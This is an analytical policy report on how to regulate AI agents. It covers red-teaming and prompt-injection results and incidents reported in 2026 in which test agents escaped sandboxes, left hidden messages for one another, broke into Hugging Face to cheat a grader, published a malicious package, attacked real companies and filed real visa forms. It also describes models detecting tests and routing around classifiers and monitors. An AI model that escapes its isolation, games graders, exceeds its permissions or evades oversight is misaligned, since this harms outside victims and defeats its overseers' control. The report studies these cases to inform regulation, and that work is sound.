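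Companies report these results in different ways. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. That average could reflect a small weakness in every scenario or serious weaknesses in only a few, which would need different repairs. According to VentureBeat, Meta publishes results for its separate protective software on a public benchmark. Those results are hard to compare with tests of a finished product.

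A company also chooses which results to emphasise. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for playing down weaker protection against prompt injection by reporting it under a reassuring headline. A regulator could reduce these problems by specifying the tasks, number of attempts and safeguards used in tests, and by requiring an attacker that adapts.

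### Two weeks with live agents

Competitions measure success on tasks their organisers choose. Shapira and colleagues instead let twenty AI researchers look for any weakness they could find in a group of working agents. The agents ran for two weeks on isolated virtual machines, with their own email accounts, persistent memory and access to Discord. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others Kimi K2.5, an open model.

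The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches. In one, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Another agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent supplied it, including the number and bank details. A tester who had asked only for the Social Security number would have concluded that the agent protected it.

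Some attacks failed. One agent refused to forge the sender of an email, despite assurances that it was a harmless exercise. Two others rejected a message from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account, which the message described as stolen. If the story had been true, the impostor could have used that account to reassure them.

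Shapira and colleagues found that an agent can refuse an obvious request and comply with a slightly different one, so a list of forbidden phrases would offer little protection. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and they tested early prototypes with few restrictions, so the breaches don't show how a well-protected product would perform.

### What red-teaming leaves unknown

As with mock attacks on nuclear plants, a failed attack on an agent proves much less than a successful one. If testers make 1,000 attempts and all fail, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.3%, but only for attempts like theirs.

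Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt have easily defeated defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which included a contest against ten models and five defences. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Threat-led tests for European banks likewise have no pass mark.

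Red-teaming also tends to neglect slow attacks. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark that covered attacks spanning several sessions, such as a false memory that causes harm weeks later. The competition tested only a single turn by the agent, so participants couldn't adapt their approach to what it did.

Regular testing is still worth requiring, as European Union law does for the most capable general-purpose models, because it finds weaknesses that developers can repair. But the results need careful handling. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the successful attacks on its own models and sent the full set to the British and American government AI institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on an open model but not on any of the closed ones. The NRC handles the weaknesses it finds at nuclear plants in much the same way, though the competition also published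 the attack success rate for each named model.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Since testing can't find every weakness, deployers also need to limit the damage from an attack that succeeds. Under the principle of least privilege, they give an agent only the permissions it needs for its current task. An agent that only summarises an inbox needs no permission to send email, so a planted instruction to forward private messages would fail even if the model tried to follow it. Ordinary software can enforce this limit, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

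Least privilege is easier if every agent has its own account and credentials. The deployer can then see which agent took an action, and can cut off a hijacked one without locking out people or other agents. Guda and colleagues describe what happened without this in a live system that checked the identity of applicants for consumer credit. The company's access system was built for accounts that each belonged to an employee with a job description. It had no process for giving an agent narrower access, so the agents ended up with service accounts that could do far more than any of their tasks required. No one had attacked the system, but reviewers found permissions that nobody could justify.

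The agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment had far more access than the principle of least privilege allows. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions, and they often took orders from people who were not their owners. Software that verified the sender and blocked strangers' requests would have prevented several of the breaches. Shapira and colleagues report that in February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative that prioritises agent identity and authorisation.

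But least privilege can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions an agent needs. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to the agent's task. An agent that sorts email has to be able to mark messages as read, and that permission was enough to hide the contract deadline. Guda and colleagues' system gave the model only selected fields from applicants' documents, but an applicant could still put a malicious instruction in one of those fields. If the instruction changed the credit decision, the lender might also give an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal, which would break American law.

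Deployers therefore combine several protections. Anthropic's coding agent pairs the probes on incoming material with a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. The real figure is probably higher, because wording that disguises an instruction may also make the resulting action look harmless. Some attacks also bypass a protection entirely. As Chu's survey emphasises, a filter on incoming email will not catch an instruction hidden in a tool's description.

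### Vetting the users

Least privilege does little against misuse, because the user may be authorized to run the agent. Providers instead train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers and defenders often make similar requests, such as mapping a network or testing a website for weaknesses.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, without its usual extra safeguards, on 61 malicious coding requests and 61 legitimate ones. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. If 100 out of 10,000 such requests were malicious, then at those rates the model would refuse about 90 of the malicious requests and help with about ten, and it would fail to help with about 158 legitimate ones. Attackers could also reword refused requests and try again.

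With vetted access, the provider assesses the person making a request rather than the request itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work must apply through a verification programme.

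As with a security clearance, the provider checks an applicant once and then allows work that it would block for a stranger. This approach also has the same weaknesses, since a vetted organisation may employ a dishonest person or have its credentials stolen. The provider therefore still needs to monitor use after granting access.

The case for vetting users is stronger for more capable models. OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Giving such a model to everyone would let many criminals carry out attacks they could not have built themselves. Vetting can't stop them from using an open model, which anyone can download and run, so it protects the public only while restricted models are more capable than open ones.

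The restrictions also affect people who defend systems. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a risky cyber or biology request, they can pass it from Fable to an older model. In the test with fixed attacks, this happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs. Ordinary coding would probably trigger the classifiers less often, because the test material contained planted attacks. But defenders who examine malicious code work with this kind of material. A bank's security team can apply for Mythos to avoid the restriction. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need Mythos just as much, but Anthropic's announcement invites only organisations to apply.

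## What if the agent itself acts against its instructions?

Vetting users protects against people who would direct an agent to do harm. In 2026, however, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems although nobody had told them to attack those organisations and no outsider had tampered with the agents. Neither product-defect regulation nor security regulation fits these misaligned actions neatly, because the makers can change the behaviour, as they would repair a fault, but the agents also looked for ways around obstacles, as attackers do.

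### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got around the isolation and left messages for one another on an internal software server. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

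Some of the test's 898 tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but material they had read online suggested that the grader also checked the method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

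One of the agents wrote that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, and then paused, but it continued after another agent posted "GO". Others declined to take part.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

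The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests, where it eventually found four incidents. In each, the model's task was to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
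| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and took user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
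| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's systems after its practice target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. The broken command was clearly a fault in the test software, however one judges the model's later behaviour.

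Milder cases became public in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but said that some of the websites belonged to government agencies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a model filed one visa application through the State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. The department had processed none of them when the problem came to light. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that agents also sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

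Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents filed the applications after practice environments failed to load. If so, they behaved like several models in the security tests, which also turned to real systems after their practice targets became unreachable. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the applications prompted a White House task force to tell AI companies to report such behaviour.

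### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent.) The prompt had said there was no internet access, so the models arguably had good reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped after identifying its target as real.

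By 31 August Anthropic had acknowledged both a failure of operational security and problems with the models' behaviour (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September it published a much longer assessment, in which it concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. It found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task, which it calls recklessness. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

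Most of the new evidence came from replays, in which Anthropic returned a model to a chosen moment in the incident, changed what it could see and let it continue.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, clear recognition of such evidence appeared in the model's written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently tell real systems from simulated ones, but did so much less often during the task.

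Another experiment tested the July explanation more directly. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. In replays, Anthropic added signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

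The replays also made the July example less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted the research model at the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 had never held the supposed false belief. It wrote that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it, it always conceded that it had no permission.

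These experiments are limited because the replays began partway through transcripts that sometimes already contained misconduct, AI graders scored most of the results, and nobody can directly observe what a model believes. But the main finding is about what Mythos 5 did when the evidence changed, so it holds whether or not the model's stated belief was sincere.

The July explanation was correct but incomplete. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline. But as with the PocketOS database, both a control outside the model and the model's own restraint had to fail.

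### One run in 23,500

A product regulator might have read the July review as a defect report. Anthropic had examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems. That is a failure rate of

6 / 141,006 ≈ 1 / 23,500

The calculation counts the six runs as separate failures, but four of them were attacks on the same company during the same exercise. If the regulator counts three independent incidents instead, the rate is 1 in 47,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

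The rate also doesn't reflect severity, since it counts taking several hundred rows of a company's data the same as publishing malicious software that anyone could install. OpenAI's case would be even harder to count because its agents passed discoveries to one another, and failure statistics usually assume that one faulty unit doesn't make others fail.

Anthropic had also instructed the models to attack something and removed the safeguards that would normally block cyberattacks, so an ordinary user asking for help with a spreadsheet faces much less danger than 1 in 23,500 suggests. But the 141,006 runs were those in which a model could have reached the internet, and most of them probably didn't have both an open connection and an unreachable target. If only 600 had both, the failure rate under those conditions would have been 1 in 100. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar sent Anthropic a letter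 asking which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts that contained the Opus 4.6 incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as severe as the four it knew about. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. This apparent failure rate was nearly 3,000 times lower than the earlier one, even though Anthropic had found one more bad run and the models involved had not improved.

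Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do this kind of harm. An automated scan found signs of internet access, such as web addresses, in 9.2 million of them, and counting only those gives a rate of 1 in 1.3 million. Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 scenario, using an exercise that the model could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the simulated runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

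The failure rate might be 1 in 69 million or four in five, depending on the conditions. The simulation probably overstates the rate, because its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A regulator needs the rate in the conditions an agent will meet at work, but Anthropic says it does not know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions arise there.

Complaints from victims won't fill the gap, because victims may not notice an intrusion. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed theirs. According to Infosecurity Magazine, independent researchers reported in September that AI agents had left about 18,000 messages on a little-known German wiki while doing web research, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. OpenAI acknowledged that developers have no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

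### What product law can do

Strict liability has an advantage here because it requires no proof of intent. A court could apply the risk-utility test and look for a safer alternative design without having to decide whether Mythos 5 really mistook the internet for a simulation.

Anthropic's own account describes a possible alternative. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks where the model was rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that this training made the model lazy, and its employees found the other version much more usable, so the company chose that one. It now considers leaving out the training a mistake and no longer thinks the training did much to cause laziness.

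In the test, C was the usefulness lost to the extra training, which was probably less than Anthropic had thought. The injured company would still have to show that the training made harm less likely. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. That is decent evidence of a safer design, but it does not establish that the safer version would not have published the package.

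Another difficulty is that strict product liability generally covers products a company has sold or distributed, and these models did their damage during the developers' own tests. Victims would more likely have to prove negligence. Criminal hacking law is a poor substitute because it usually depends on a person's intent.

Applying recall rules to this behaviour requires deciding what counts as normal operation. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. But in its simulations of ordinary software and data-engineering work, where the model could not finish without testing or crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The PocketOS agent faced a similar choice when its credential did not match. Blocked tasks are common enough that a maker should expect them. Under the reasoning in the General Motors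 wheel case, which included failures from foreseeable abuse, a maker would struggle to dismiss them as abnormal use.

### Products that react to tests

Testers normally assume that a product behaves the same way whether or not they are testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software used signals such as speed and steering position to recognise an official emissions test, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software when the scandal broke in September 2015.

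Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by putting portable measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. More laboratory tests would not have exposed it. The US Environmental Protection Agency then told carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions, and the European Union made on-road tests part of the approval process for new models from 2017.

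AI models can also recognise many tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given a random test and a random real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human baseline. Models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

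There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of an alignment test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents studied published descriptions of their test and planned around the grader.

Suppose an agent recognises a share t of its tests and always behaves well in them. If its true rate of harmful actions is p, testers will measure only

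p × (1 − t)

If p is 1% and t is 90%, they would measure 0.1%. More tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. By the rule of three, 300,000 tests without a failure normally show that p is below 1 in 100,000. But if the agent recognised 99% of them, only 3,000 were informative, and those show that p is below 1 in 1,000.

A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real work. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every run with a severely harmful action included reasoning, correctly, that the situation was at least partly fake. A model that treats simulated harm as harmless will behave better in real work if it can tell the two apart. If it can't, it may do real harm. This risk was absent in the Volkswagen case, since a car whose software wrongly detected a laboratory test on the road would only have polluted less. Mythos 5 mistook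 the internet for an exercise, or at least claimed to, and attacked real companies.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but a model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company that built it wanting it to. American emissions law is a good model for such cases because regulators don't have to prove a motive. With some exceptions, it bans any device that makes pollution controls less effective in normal driving. A similar rule for agents could forbid large differences between their behaviour in tests and in use.

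The gap would be harder to measure for agents than for cars. An inspector can let a car pollute for an hour during a road test, but can't let an agent attack a real company to see whether it will. Regulators would have to monitor agents' real work and run tests built from records of it, similar to Anthropic's replays.

### The agent as an insider

An AI agent, like an employee with a password, can do harm without breaking in. Security managers plan for careless employees as well as spies, so the comparison holds even if an agent has no motives of its own. It suggests vetting agents, putting them on probation, limiting their access and being ready to revoke it.

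Vetting an agent means testing it before giving it access. A new model has no history for investigators to check, but its developer can run it through thousands of trials and repeat the same situation with one fact changed, which no investigator could do with a person.

Interviews are less reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when Anthropic asked in the ordinary way and 27% when Anthropic promised it a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal state, whose role is somewhat like a polygraph's. They gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts, but one of the tools can produce made-up explanations.

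During probation, an agent would start with low-risk work, close supervision and few permissions. Anthropic now asks outside testers to take a similar approach before a series of security tests, by having the model try to escape its sealed environment while people watch and by checking that each task has a solution. An agent's record can also count for every copy, at least until the next update, so a regulator could gather years of experience in days.

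Limited access is the easiest measure to transfer. Anthropic wants security tests to have no internet connection by default. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Prompts should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that the model has no access. If the block on access fails, the instruction still applies, but a claim of no access becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees. Instructions can lose their effect after a few turns, however. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

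Agents also need monitoring after they get access, but monitoring has a mixed record. The classifier that guards Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. OpenAI says its current monitor, which also reads reasoning, would have triggered an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

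Revoking an agent's access is simpler than dismissing an employee. A deployer can cancel the agent's credentials, and a provider can withdraw the whole model, which is much like recalling a product. OpenAI did this when it quarantined the weights of its research model.

The analogy is weakest on deterrence. Jack Teixeira's 15-year sentence may discourage others from leaking documents, but there is no evidence that an agent fears prison or the loss of its job. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, which changes the model itself. If they do this carelessly, the model may learn to hide the behaviour, so Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning.

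Employers rely on honest employees to report dishonest ones, but an agent's colleagues may be copies of the same model with the same weaknesses. Insider-threat programmes mostly look for one person behaving oddly, whereas OpenAI's agents divided up the work and encouraged one another. The refusals show that copies don't always act alike, but refusing did not stop the break-in.

Finally, a developer can alter a model's character, which an employer can't do with an employee. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. The company discarded three days of training, restarted from an earlier version and changed the tasks. Because a developer can do this, it is far more responsible for an agent's conduct than an employer is for a spy's.

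### Defect, insider threat or a third category

The case for calling misaligned actions defects rests on that responsibility. The developer chose the training, which seems to have contributed to these incidents. OpenAI found that some models had received rewards after getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and Anthropic's newer models did better in most of its simulations. The misconfigured tests were ordinary mistakes too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that no model had decided to break out, and the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, describes a malfunction. Calling these actions defects also prevents a company from blaming its agent, as Air Canada tried to with its chatbot.

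Unlike a defective part, an AI agent can work around a repair. When Anthropic's classifier blocked an action by Mythos 5 in replays, the model often tried a similar action by another route. After OpenAI rebuilt a server that its agents had misused, the agents regained internet access within days. A regulator who waited to establish a failure rate before ordering a patch would be too slow to deal with this behavior.

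Those facts favour treating agents as potential insider threats. A deployer can limit an agent's access without settling whether it is confused, reckless or pursuing some aim of its own, because the limits work in each case. They also suit rare disasters, where waiting for data is unacceptable. But the label is risky because it makes the developer sound like a victim and suggests that the agent is hostile. Anthropic found little sign of hostility in its models. They pursued only the assigned task, and it found no attempt to evade oversight.

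A third category would treat an agent as a product that its maker can change but that can also work around controls like an adversary. It would also cover behaviour that goes beyond recklessness, such as what Anthropic calls "agentic misalignment", in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. The category could combine duties from both traditions by making the provider responsible for repairs regardless of intent and the deployer responsible for limiting access. It could also require tests that account for the agent recognising them, and preserved transcripts so that outsiders can check the developer's diagnosis. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and METR and Redwood Research have examined OpenAI's case, but both developers chose to allow this scrutiny.

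A separate category would help with investigations and statistics, but emergency duties shouldn't depend on it, because classifying an incident takes time. Anthropic reached its September diagnosis 41 days after its July one, even with full access to the models and their records. A duty to preserve evidence and warn victims should therefore depend on something that can be recognised immediately, such as an agent entering a system without permission. Anthropic could have recognised that on 24 July, the day after its search began.

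## How does European Union law combine the two?

European Union law regulates AI agents as products and adds security duties to the product rules. It has no separate category for agents that act against their instructions. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems and the models inside them. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices, and the Product Liability Directive determines when people can claim compensation for a defective product.

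Many of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, mostly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

### The AI Act as product law

The European Commission, which enforces parts of the AI Act, considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models broad enough to cover agents. In 2026, it still described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a technology list that inspection bodies use when they apply for official recognition.

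The duties that apply to an agent depend mostly on whether it is "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a sensitive use on the Act's list, such as hiring or credit scoring. Classification depends on the intended purpose, so a program that ranks CVs is high-risk, while a coding agent that could delete a company's database usually is not. The Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026. They are not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators.

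Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Such a threshold is in effect a maximum failure rate, though the Act lets the provider choose the number.

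Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closest to what matters for agents but will be hard to achieve in practice.

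The provider must complete a conformity assessment before the sale. For hiring and most other uses on the list, the provider does this assessment itself. Only some biometric systems need an outside body to do it.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it is sold. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think the system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling the system remotely, so a recall does not require returning the system.

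The provider must also report serious incidents. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original law, defines a serious incident as one that leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. It is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

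The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that, under draft guidance, the reporting duty would cover even harm that an AI system causes only indirectly, for example by giving an incorrect medical analysis. But the definition requires actual harm, so a provider would not have to report near misses like Waymo's school-bus incidents.

Article 73 also protects evidence. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the causes of an incident. This rule would have been useful after the 2026 break-ins, when outsiders depended on the developers to preserve the transcripts, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

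### Security duties inside the AI Act

Article 15(5) is a security rule. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err, which would include prompt injection.

The words "unauthorised third parties" limit this duty to attacks by outsiders. An employer who uses a screening agent to exclude older applicants is an authorised user, and an agent that searches for login credentials without being told to is not a third party. The provider would have to address both risks under the general risk management duty in Article 9.

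The Act's other main security duties, in Article 55, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others, based partly on their autonomy and use of tools.

Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of these models must carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Adversarial testing and protection from attack are security duties. Incident reporting comes from product law, although here the provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

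The details are in the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused.

The Code's chapter on safety and security comes closest to treating an agent as both a product and a possible adversary. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Like product regulation, the Code requires each company to set acceptable levels of risk in advance and check the model against them before release.

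Other parts of the chapter resemble the rules for nuclear plants. Each company writes a security goal that names the attackers it plans to stop, including insiders. The measures against insiders include background checks on staff with access to a model's weights, and sandboxes to stop the model itself from copying itself out or sabotaging the company's work. Testers have to reduce the chance that a model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test. The Code also lists vetted access and ways to identify agents as possible safeguards.

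Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act contains little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. The Code binds only model providers, so a firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model has no matching duty unless its agent is high-risk.

### A first test of the model rules

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the requests concerned break-ins that summer by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*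 (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, and the agents caused the damage during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a simulated environment. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their tests inside a simulated environment.

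However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, even if the company continues to test it. The Commission's case therefore looks strongest for models already on sale, and weakest for the research model behind most of OpenAI's incident, which the company never intended to release.

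The available penalties also suit released models better. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall does not affect a model that only its developer uses, though the developer could still face a large fine, of up to 3% of yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that the first formal cases could open that month.

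A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than legal uncertainty does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic alone searched about 481 million transcripts after the break-ins, so the AI Office will have to rely heavily on what companies choose to examine.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

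The Cyber Resilience Act uses product law to impose security duties. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Makers must assess the risk of attack, design the product accordingly, and attach the CE mark that also appears on toys and household appliances. They can assess most products' compliance themselves, but some kinds, such as firewalls, need stricter checks. Authorities can order an insecure product off the market.

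The duties concern the maker's process more than the result. A maker must document vulnerabilities, fix them without delay, and supply security updates throughout a declared support period, but it does not have to prove that no flaws remain.

The requirement that products reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities" is awkward for agents. Prompt injection succeeded against every model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, so a literal reading might keep all agents off the market. But the requirement depends on the maker's risk assessment, and a maker could argue that an agent's narrow permissions prevent a planted instruction from doing much harm. If authorities accept that argument, makers would have a good reason to apply least privilege.

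Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale. When a maker learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026, *Certifying Ghosts*). The maker must also report severe security incidents. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027.

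These deadlines are much shorter than the AI Act's usual 15 days, which makes sense because an attacker can use the same flaw again within minutes. The law generally doesn't require anyone to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. This avoids creating a large central store of unexploited flaws, which attackers would want to steal.

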